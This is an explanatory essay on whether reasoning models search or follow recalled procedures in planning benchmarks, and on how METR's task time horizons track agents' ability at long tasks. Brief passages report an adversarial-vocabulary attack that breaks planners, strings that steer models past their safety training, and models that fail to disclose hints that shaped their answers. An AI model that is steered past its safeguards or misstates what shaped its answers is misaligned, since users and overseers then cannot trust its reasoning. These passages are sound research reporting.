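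Sokoban is a better test of search, because no simple routine solves it and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini's 15 solutions are therefore some evidence that it can compare alternatives. But most of those 15 may have been easy problems, since the set ranges from 1 box to 78.

The planners also use far fewer computing resources. They typically finish within seconds on one processor core with 8 gibibytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gibibytes of graphics-processor memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. We can't infer from this difference whether a model searches, but it does mean that the results of 245 and 234 were not obtained with equal resources.

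### What survives renaming

Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to passing the renaming test that Kambhampati and his group used on earlier models. It lost under 6% of its solved problems, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek-R1, so any retrieval it does can't depend much on familiar words.

The model recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport behind the random strings, so it could still depend on familiar structure. But if it had needed to recognise a domain to solve it, most of its losses should have been in the other four domains. It lost seven problems in each group of four. Small differences in single domains mean little, since each model had only one attempt per problem and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld problems with random names than with ordinary ones.

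This is good evidence against recall of known domains. However, three of the four unrecognised domains (Childsnack, Miconic and Spanner) have simple routines that a model could work out from the rules, and these three account for 119 of the 134 renamed problems the model solved in the four domains. Working out a routine from unfamiliar rules goes well beyond retrieval, but it isn't search among plans.

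Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote far more on renamed problems, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. Renaming adds no states to search, so the model either used the extra text to keep track of the symbols or had been relying on the ordinary names to make good choices. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports a similar effect in a system that lets a model repair its own plans. Misleading names made Qwen3-32B write much longer chains of thought, and it needed a higher token limit to reach 70% success. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses Mystery Blocksworld and suggests that reasoning models build problem-specific internal representations as they write, and that this explains part of their advantage over ordinary models.

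The mistakes that renaming causes look like slips in applying the rules. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced Blocksworld's vocabulary, and the share of valid plans from the language model they tested fell from 67.5% to 40%. The entire drop came from malformed or illegal actions. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports that renaming caused only a mild loss when models had to work out the state of a game several moves ahead. Random strings did less harm there than neutral labels such as "term1" and "term2", perhaps because similar labels are easy to mix up.

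Names chosen to make a model fail can be harder for it to handle than random strings. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent such names for reasoning models. They rewarded it whenever the target model's plan failed, with a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. A second model processed the target's chains of thought and provided feedback on where the target had difficulty. The resulting names cut planning success by over 70%, even on fairly easy problems, and worked against models of different designs.

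This attack affects reasoning models but would not affect a classical planner, so the meanings of words clearly still interfere with how these models apply the rules they are given. But the attack can't show that the models retrieve plans, because word meanings can interfere with a task that doesn't rely on retrieval. For example, people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, even though they are looking at the colour rather than recalling it from memory.

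### Blocksworld without blocks

Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems of increasing size, and rewrote each one as a puzzle about a graph. The table becomes a fixed point called the root, the hand becomes a "transfer node" with room for one item, and a block resting on another becomes a link between two points. Unstacking block 37 from block 14 becomes detaching n37 from n14. Each plan for one version translates directly into a plan for the other. The new wording is easy to read, unlike random strings, but it doesn't mention blocks or towers, which might trigger retrieval of the usual solution method.

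| What grows | Solved as blocks | Solved as a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the towers, with one goal block | 13 of 48 | 14 of 48 |
| Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| Height, towers and goal blocks together | 16 of 33 | 14 of 33 |

Many of these problems are very large. In its best result on the second set, Gemini placed 104 goal blocks from 104 different towers in 766 actions, the fewest possible. Every valid plan it produced for the first and third sets was also optimal. Removing the vocabulary of blocks barely changed how many problems Gemini solved, although it didn't always solve the same ones.

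Bohnet and colleagues emphasise that classical planners failed much sooner. In the second set, LAMA couldn't solve any problem with more than 24 towers. But the comparison is hardly fair, because Bohnet and colleagues gave the planners only 60 seconds per problem, whereas Corrêa and colleagues gave them 30 minutes.

### An abrupt failure

When all aspects of the problems grew together, Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for the 15 smallest block problems, a total of 2,252 actions without a mistake, but solved only one of the 18 larger problems. The larger problems needed 851 actions on average. If the model had a constant error rate per action that gave it a 50% chance of completing the first 2,252 actions, it would have a 77% chance of completing a plan of 851. So small errors adding up at a constant rate don't explain the drop.

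Bohnet and colleagues suspect a strict limit on working memory or on how long the model can simulate a plan. Their graph results make a fixed limit hard to believe. In graph form, the same model solved six of the problems it had failed in block form, including the largest of all, which has over 5,000 points and needs 1,284 actions. It also failed the smallest problem, which needs 22 actions.

Five of the 17 invalid block plans in this set look like near misses. They had the optimal number of actions, which suggests that the method was correct but a block was wrong somewhere. Other plans were far off. In the set where only the number of towers grew, Gemini gave a 16-action plan for a problem that needed 1,614 actions. It apparently did not attempt a full plan, as happens with some models on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

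### When the goals interleave

Bohnet and colleagues report a 58% success rate with either one or two goal blocks per tower, but their detailed tables show that only about a third of problems were solved in each case (14 of 43 with one goal block and 18 of 50 with two). The tables do confirm that optimal plans were rarer with two goal blocks, at 5 of 50 compared with 9 of 43.

With 12 towers, the best plan has 152 actions and Gemini's had 182. The efficient method moves the upper goal block in each tower straight to its final place. Putting it on the table first adds two actions per tower, which would account for 24 of the 30 extra actions. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on a cruder routine when its usual one doesn't fit.

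That explanation is incomplete. With 18 towers, the same detour accounts for only 36 of the 90 wasted actions. Gemini also found optimal plans with 28 and 72 towers, which it could not have done if it always used the cruder routine.

### Step-by-step simulation or a mental map?

Bohnet and colleagues offer two explanations of how the model handles such long plans, and think both could be partly right. The first is step-by-step simulation, in which the model works through the problem in writing. In one example, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. The model lists the seven blocks above block 3 and the three above block 16 in its chain of thought, then uses this list as its memory as it writes out two actions to remove each block.

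The second explanation is that the model stores a geometric picture. Some networks that memorise a graph during training place linked points close together in their internal space, which lets them locate a distant goal without following every link. A model with such a picture of the towers could find the right one directly. Bohnet and colleagues raise this possibility because they doubt that written simulation can explain how the model picks the right facts out of a long shuffled list.

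Attention alone may explain that, though, since each layer can compare a question such as "what is on block 3?" with every fact in the prompt at once. Also, researchers have seen the geometric effect only in graphs that a network learned during training, but these towers appear only in the prompt.

The length of the reasoning suggests simulation, because successful chains of thought in every set of problems used about 47 tokens per action in the optimal plan. At that rate, a 500-action plan needs about 23,500 tokens. This is well below the limit that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached, so running out of tokens probably didn't cause the sudden failures on plans of around 500 actions.

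The steady ratio is evidence against extensive search. A system that compares plans has to write more when there are more wrong turns to rule out, and extra towers add wrong turns much faster than they add necessary actions. A model that knows which blocks to move, and works through them in order, would produce the ratio that Bohnet and colleagues found. They describe the model as running a search algorithm inside the text, but the information it looks up is which block sits on which. They concede in a footnote that it might just be applying a pattern repeatedly.

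Google provided only summaries of the chains of thought, so the summaries may omit some abandoned attempts. The token counts, however, cover the full reasoning.

### The generate-and-test reply

Kambhampati's group can accept all of these scores and still deny that the models search. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) starts from the familiar idea that generating many answers and testing each one improves an unreliable guesser. LLM-Modulo does this while it works on a problem.

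They argue that with reasoning models the testing happens earlier, during training, when a program checks the model's answers. After enough rounds, the model's first answer tends to be one that the program would have passed. When a user asks a question, the model still retrieves an answer without testing it, but the answers it retrieves are much better because the results of past tests are built into the model.

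On this view, a chain of thought works like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, possibly by bringing the problem closer to ones the model trained on. The text doesn't have to make sense to a person to have this effect. Other researchers have found meaningless strings that steer models into ignoring their safety training. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" may appear only because people write them when they work through problems.

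This account explains why planning scores jumped when developers began to reward checked answers, and why a model might write "let me check" and then repeat its mistake. It also predicts that models will do badly on problems unlike those in their training. The small model that Belcamino and colleagues trained with a validator fits this prediction, since it failed completely in new domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results don't refute the prediction, because all eight domains were public before Google released the model.

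The reply is weak in that it stretches the word "retrieval" a long way. If training has taught a model to read arbitrary rules, work out a routine and apply it to hundreds of objects it has never seen, then the model is retrieving a general method for solving planning problems, and most people would call using such a method "planning". Kambhampati and colleagues' account would also describe how a system becomes intelligent, if a saying they themselves mention, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is right that intelligence consists in moving the test into the generator.

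### Mazes with the wrong working

The claim about chains of thought is easier to test than the claim about retrieval. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used chains that a program can check line by line. They trained small networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each maze came with a record of how the search algorithm A* solved it, followed by the correct path. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and always chooses the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled from the start and estimated distance to the goal. The record has a line for each square A* adds to the list and each square it finishes exploring.

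For a second group of networks, the researchers swapped the records between mazes. Each maze kept its correct path, but the record before that path described a search through a different maze.

| Type of maze | Record in the training data | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
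| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

The networks needed a record, but an irrelevant one worked at least as well as a correct one. Adding a few swapped records to a correct set lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as their share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore suggest that a record helps because it is consistent, whether or not it is correct.

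They then trained the networks further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths, as developers do with reasoning models. The accuracy of the network trained on correct records of looped mazes rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its records that were valid fell from 81% to 43%. Rewarding answers can therefore make a model more accurate while making its written reasoning less valid.

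Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, used the same approach to test whether models reason longer when a problem requires more work. They gave a network trained on mazes 100 grids with no walls, where almost any direct route works. It solved five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. The length of its reasoning increased with the work A* required on mazes like those in its training, but the two were unrelated on a different type of maze. A long chain of thought may therefore indicate that a problem is unfamiliar, which would also fit Gemini 3.1 Pro's longer reasoning on renamed problems.

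These experiments show that a network can learn to give right answers after irrelevant text, but not that a network trained on correct text ignores it. The swapped records were irrelevant to the mazes, so the networks trained on them must have worked out the paths in some other way. The network trained on correct records of loop-free mazes usually produced valid records. Among its correct answers, 97.7% came with a valid record, even though a single bad line makes a record invalid. It would be strange if producing such accurate records didn't help the network at all.

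The networks were also tiny, with about 380 million parameters, and were trained only on mazes. The researchers got broadly similar results when they trained Qwen3 8B, a full language model, on the same kinds of data. But that experiment also tests what a model can learn from unusual training data, and existing reasoning models may use their own text differently.

### Do large models use what they write?

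A more direct test is to change a reasoning model's chain of thought and see whether its answer changes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes this the criterion for trusting the text. If the answers hardly change, the text is weak evidence about the computation behind them. Longer text gives a model more computation regardless of what it contains, so the comparison should also hold the amount of computation constant, as *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) stresses.

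When He and colleagues replaced chains of thought with filler, they found that large models do respond to such changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models and compared 45,000 answers with and without them. The hints influenced the answers, but the models didn't report this influence.

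The content of a chain of thought can matter even if its wording doesn't. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that models did almost as well on arithmetic and similar tasks when their chains contained only intermediate results. On five-digit multiplication, they did even better when each result was encoded as one special token that a person couldn't read.

*State over Tokens* distinguishes how a model uses its tokens from what a reader takes them to mean in English. A model could keep an accurate list of failed attempts in a notation that looks like nonsense, or write a convincing story of trial and error that plays no part in its answer. This distinction partly reconciles the two sides. The maze experiments are a good reason not to count a model's "wait, that fails" as proof of search, but the filler experiment makes it unlikely that large models' chains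 of thought play no part in their answers.

Mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its answer also need careful checking. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives two examples in which a model trained by reinforcement learning misdescribed a noughts-and-crosses board and still chose an optimal move. These examples are weak evidence that the move came from somewhere other than the written reasoning, because a random move could easily have been optimal too. In the first position, only two squares are free and the player loses with either, so any legal move counts as optimal. In the second, four of the six free squares lead to a draw with best play, so a random choice would be optimal two times in three.

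### How to tell search from a recalled procedure

The amount a model writes can help show whether it searches, if researchers control the problems well. They could build problems whose plans are equally long but which contain different numbers of tempting dead ends. A model that searches should write more when there are more dead ends, while a model that follows a procedure should write about the same amount. The evidence so far, from the length of o1-preview's and Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, suggests that these models follow a procedure.

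Newly invented rules would be a stronger test than new names for old rules. The problems should be small, so that length isn't an obstacle, and shouldn't be solvable by a simple routine. A model that searches should do about as well on them as on familiar problems with the same number of states and dead ends, while one that relies on recalled procedures should do much worse.

Impossible problems can also help distinguish search from retrieval. Some of the impossible problems that o1-preview failed to recognise in 2024 had contradictory goals, which a careful reader can spot without any search. A better test would use goals that look reasonable but can't be reached. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on such a test would be more informative than a slightly higher score on solvable problems.

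Finally, researchers could delete the failed attempts from a chain of thought and let the model continue. If the model then made the same attempts again, it must have been using the record of its failures to avoid repeating them, as a search program does. If its later choices stayed the same, the failed attempts had not influenced them.

The claim that models recall whole plans no longer predicts much about the best models. It implied that new names would ruin their performance, but random names barely affect Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between searching and applying a procedure still has some predictive value. It helps explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the planners in Spanner but trailed them in Sokoban, and why Gemini 3 Pro's plans became wasteful when goals interleaved. It doesn't predict the failures in Miconic, where the model only had to carry out an obvious procedure.

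## What does this imply for long tasks?

The planning problems in earlier sections have exact rules, and a program can check any answer. In building software or running a research project, by contrast, the goal may be vague, the situation may change halfway through, and it may take weeks to find out whether the work was any good.

Language models have still improved quickly at long tasks. By November 2026 the best could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week, if a program could check the result. They do much worse on requests from researchers inside AI companies and on work that calls for judgement. Poor planning explains some of these failures, and slips, missing feedback and the way researchers measure task length explain others.

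### How METR measures the length of a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The evaluation group METR, where the researchers worked, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

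METR first pays people to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using a type of average that a single very slow person can't distort much. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that it can use over many steps, then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

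$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a - b \log_2 t)$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that Huang and colleagues used for planning abilities, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the agent's results. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time at which it crosses 80%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the project, and an experienced employee would often be quicker, so the agent may not be able to do everything such an employee does in two hours.

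METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. By this definition, GPT-5's running sum of 2,176 numbers wasn't a long task, because helpers could have split up the list.

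Long tasks of this kind require an agent to maintain a coherent plan. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR wrote that agents seemed to have more trouble combining actions into a sequence than with the knowledge or skill needed for single steps. Models of that period showed the same weakness in tests that compared single actions with whole plans.

### From two hours to a working week

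These are some of the 50% horizons METR has published:

| Model | Published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

All of these agents could reason in writing, without which even GPT-5.5 manages only about three minutes.

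Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. After METR updated its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth hadn't slowed by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) gives the update's doubling time as about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

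The growth has surprised even people close to the work. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks of that prediction, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, though, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and it often had to guess how long they would take people. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May, it warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are also estimates.

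*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest.

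The rate of growth is therefore better established than any single horizon, but it could still be biased. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether METR did this.

### Does the risk of failure build up steadily?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate would then halve over a fixed period, as radioactivity does:

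$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. It implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would achieve 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 39 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than two minutes.

METR's results for GPT-5 allow a direct test of whether its failure rate is constant. If it were, GPT-5 would have a 40% to 63% chance of success on each task that takes a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and only about 3% to 7% of these tasks would come out the same way in all six attempts. But METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

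Tasks of about the same length must therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for the model. Random errors may explain the mixed results on some tasks, but they can't explain why GPT-5 failed others every time. It may have lacked a skill those tasks required or repeatedly chosen the same bad approach, as o4-mini did on certain moves of Checkers Jumping. Some of the tasks may also have been faulty.

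A version of Ord's idea can still hold if each task has its own failure rate, but the average success rate then no longer halves each time task length increases by a fixed amount. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour on half of its tasks, and a 10% chance on the other half. It completes 50% of the one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 25% of the two-hour tasks. Instead it completes 41%, nearly all of them easier tasks.

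*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to doubt a constant failure rate. Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI system depends on how long it takes a human, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. If the failure rate were constant, difficulty would rise much more between 2 and 30 minutes, since an agent that completes half of all 30-minute tasks should complete about 95% of 2-minute ones.

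Fithian's result also implies that increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So an easy stretch of the scale doesn't explain the fast growth in horizons in 2025 and 2026.

It matters to users whether an agent's failures are random or fixed, because retrying doesn't help with a task that the agent fails every time. But a user who can tell which tasks an agent always completes can rely on it for much longer work than its 80% horizon suggests.

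### Unreliable on easy questions

Language models still make random errors, even on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 such questions in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photo have no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%. The weakest model scored 18.6% on this stricter measure.

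Some of this drop occurs because errors accumulate over several answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The scores are also lower than they would be on a random set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had gotten it wrong.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with images than with text. These failures therefore have little to do with planning. Each question needs only one reply, so the benchmark doesn't test long tasks. But an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen has to read images repeatedly, and it can fail despite a sound plan if it misreads which button is greyed out.

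### When the plan has to change

Many long tasks also require an agent to revise its plan when something unexpected happens. The 2026 benchmark PlanBench-XL tests this by blocking tools. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 51.9% of tasks under normal conditions, but on only 11.36% with tools blocked.

A likely reason GPT-5.4 did worse when tools were blocked is that it often failed to find another route or carried on with a plan that could no longer work. A blocked tool can also force an agent to take a longer route, which gives it more chances to make a mistake, but the new routes would have to be more than three times as long as the old ones for compounding errors to explain the whole drop. This result is the most direct evidence of a planning limit in this section, because the model could do many of the tasks until the usual route was blocked.

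It also fits the evidence that reasoning models mostly follow procedures. A procedure gives the next step if everything goes as expected, but an agent that loses a tool partway through a task has to compare its remaining options in a situation the procedure may not cover.

AstroReason-Bench, from January 2026, has agents plan space operations, such as scheduling a satellite's observations and its contact with ground stations, within strict physical limits. Agents built on leading models did substantially worse than specialised scheduling programs. This is consistent with Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on competition domains, where it beat classical planners overall but did best when a simple routine worked. A good satellite schedule depends instead on trade-offs among many requests for the same time and equipment.

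### Work that a program can check

Some of the longest tasks AI systems have completed are in mathematics. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

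If every agent ran the whole time, together they worked 880,000 hours, or about a century. METR's time horizon measures what one agent does on one task, so this figure isn't comparable. But it shows that many agents together can go beyond the limit of what one agent can do reliably, at least when a program can recognise a correct answer.

If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, ten thousand independent attempts will produce about ten correct answers. With a proof checker, one correct answer is enough, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. Without a checker, someone has to find the ten correct answers among thousands of wrong ones that may look equally convincing. A checker is just as useful when agents divide a proof into parts, because each agent can build on the others' checked work without inheriting their mistakes.

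This is the same arrangement as in LLM-Modulo, where GPT-4 proposed plans and a validator tested them. A validator can't come up with good steps, so these agents must have been far better at proposing them than GPT-4 was. But with a reliable way to test their steps, they didn't have to be right every time.

Models do worse when nobody can check the answer quickly. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

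Models have made some progress even on the test-design task. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on it, whereas a year earlier METR had rated every model clearly below the bar. METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

A lack of feedback makes long tasks harder both to train for and to carry out. During training, developers can't easily reward good work if success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. During a task, an agent that gets no feedback can't tell that it has gone wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a mild form of this problem in the Blocksworld simulator, which didn't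 show whether the model's actions brought it closer to the goal.

Judgement tasks also require planning, so failure at them could come from poor judgement or poor planning. But a model that plans well in software and badly in research design probably lacks a good sense of which results would be worth having, rather than the ability to plan.

### Shorter horizons inside companies

The author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam compares these horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on requests that their staff gave to AI agents. At 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's data for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment,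 and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam doesn't think forecasters were careless. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they favour neat problems over messy, ordinary work. METR has given similar warnings about its own tasks. Agents did worse on the messier ones, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

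OpenAI published its newest figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents' success rate without human help rose sharply between March and October. The first two rows of this table give that rate for two lengths of task. The last two rows are rough estimates, found by drawing a curve of METR's type through the two rates for each month:

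| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are far shorter than the task lengths that OpenAI's two rates cover, so they could be quite inaccurate, although the October estimate matches the figure that Faisal reports from Naam. The table shows that estimated growth depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, compared with nearly fourfold at METR's rate. Progress looks slowest on the 80% horizon, the measure Naam chose, which barely grew over the same period.

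The October rates also conflict with a constant failure rate. Tasks in the longer group take twice as long, so success should have fallen from 46% to about 21%, but it fell only to 35%. Many of the agents' failures must have had causes other than length.

Success also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. The average success rate across such different kinds of work will fall slowly as tasks get longer, because some requests fail even when they are short.

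One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that some of the requests may have been impossible. If 18% of requests can't succeed whatever the agent does, the agent has to complete about 98% of the others to reach the 80% success rate that an 80% horizon requires. If more than 20% are impossible, the agent can't reach that rate at any task length. METR removes flawed tasks from its benchmark when it finds them, but researchers at work often ask for things without knowing whether they can be done.

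Another objection is that, for the main comparison, Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, instead of using METR's direct measurements. Any error in that conversion carries over to the ratios of 33 and 41.

The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't easily check this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative.

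The two sets of figures may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows its systems, the same work will count as a shorter task at OpenAI than at METR, and OpenAI's horizon will look shorter too. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rates will understate the progress.

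These objections weaken Naam's ratios but don't remove the gap. A working week is still about 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated for OpenAI's agents at 50% success. Faisal reports that OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on its employees' requests than on METR's original tasks. Google found in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly speeding up the whole process.

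### Who does the planning at OpenAI?

Companies' records could also show how much of the planning in long projects people still do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the company's agents wrote, far less than writing code, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

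That small share describes what OpenAI's staff delegate, and it is only weak evidence of what the agents can do. A plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, so planning would be a small part of the text even if agents did all of it. Researchers may also keep the big decisions for themselves because they enjoy them or feel responsible for them.

The interventions would be better evidence if OpenAI recorded what each one was for. A researcher who tells an agent to abandon its approach is making up for weak planning. One who corrects a wrong file name is fixing a slip, and one who explains what the result should look like is supplying feedback that the agent couldn't get by itself. Counting the three kinds would show which weakness takes up the most human time, and whether better planning would much lengthen the tasks that agents finish alone.
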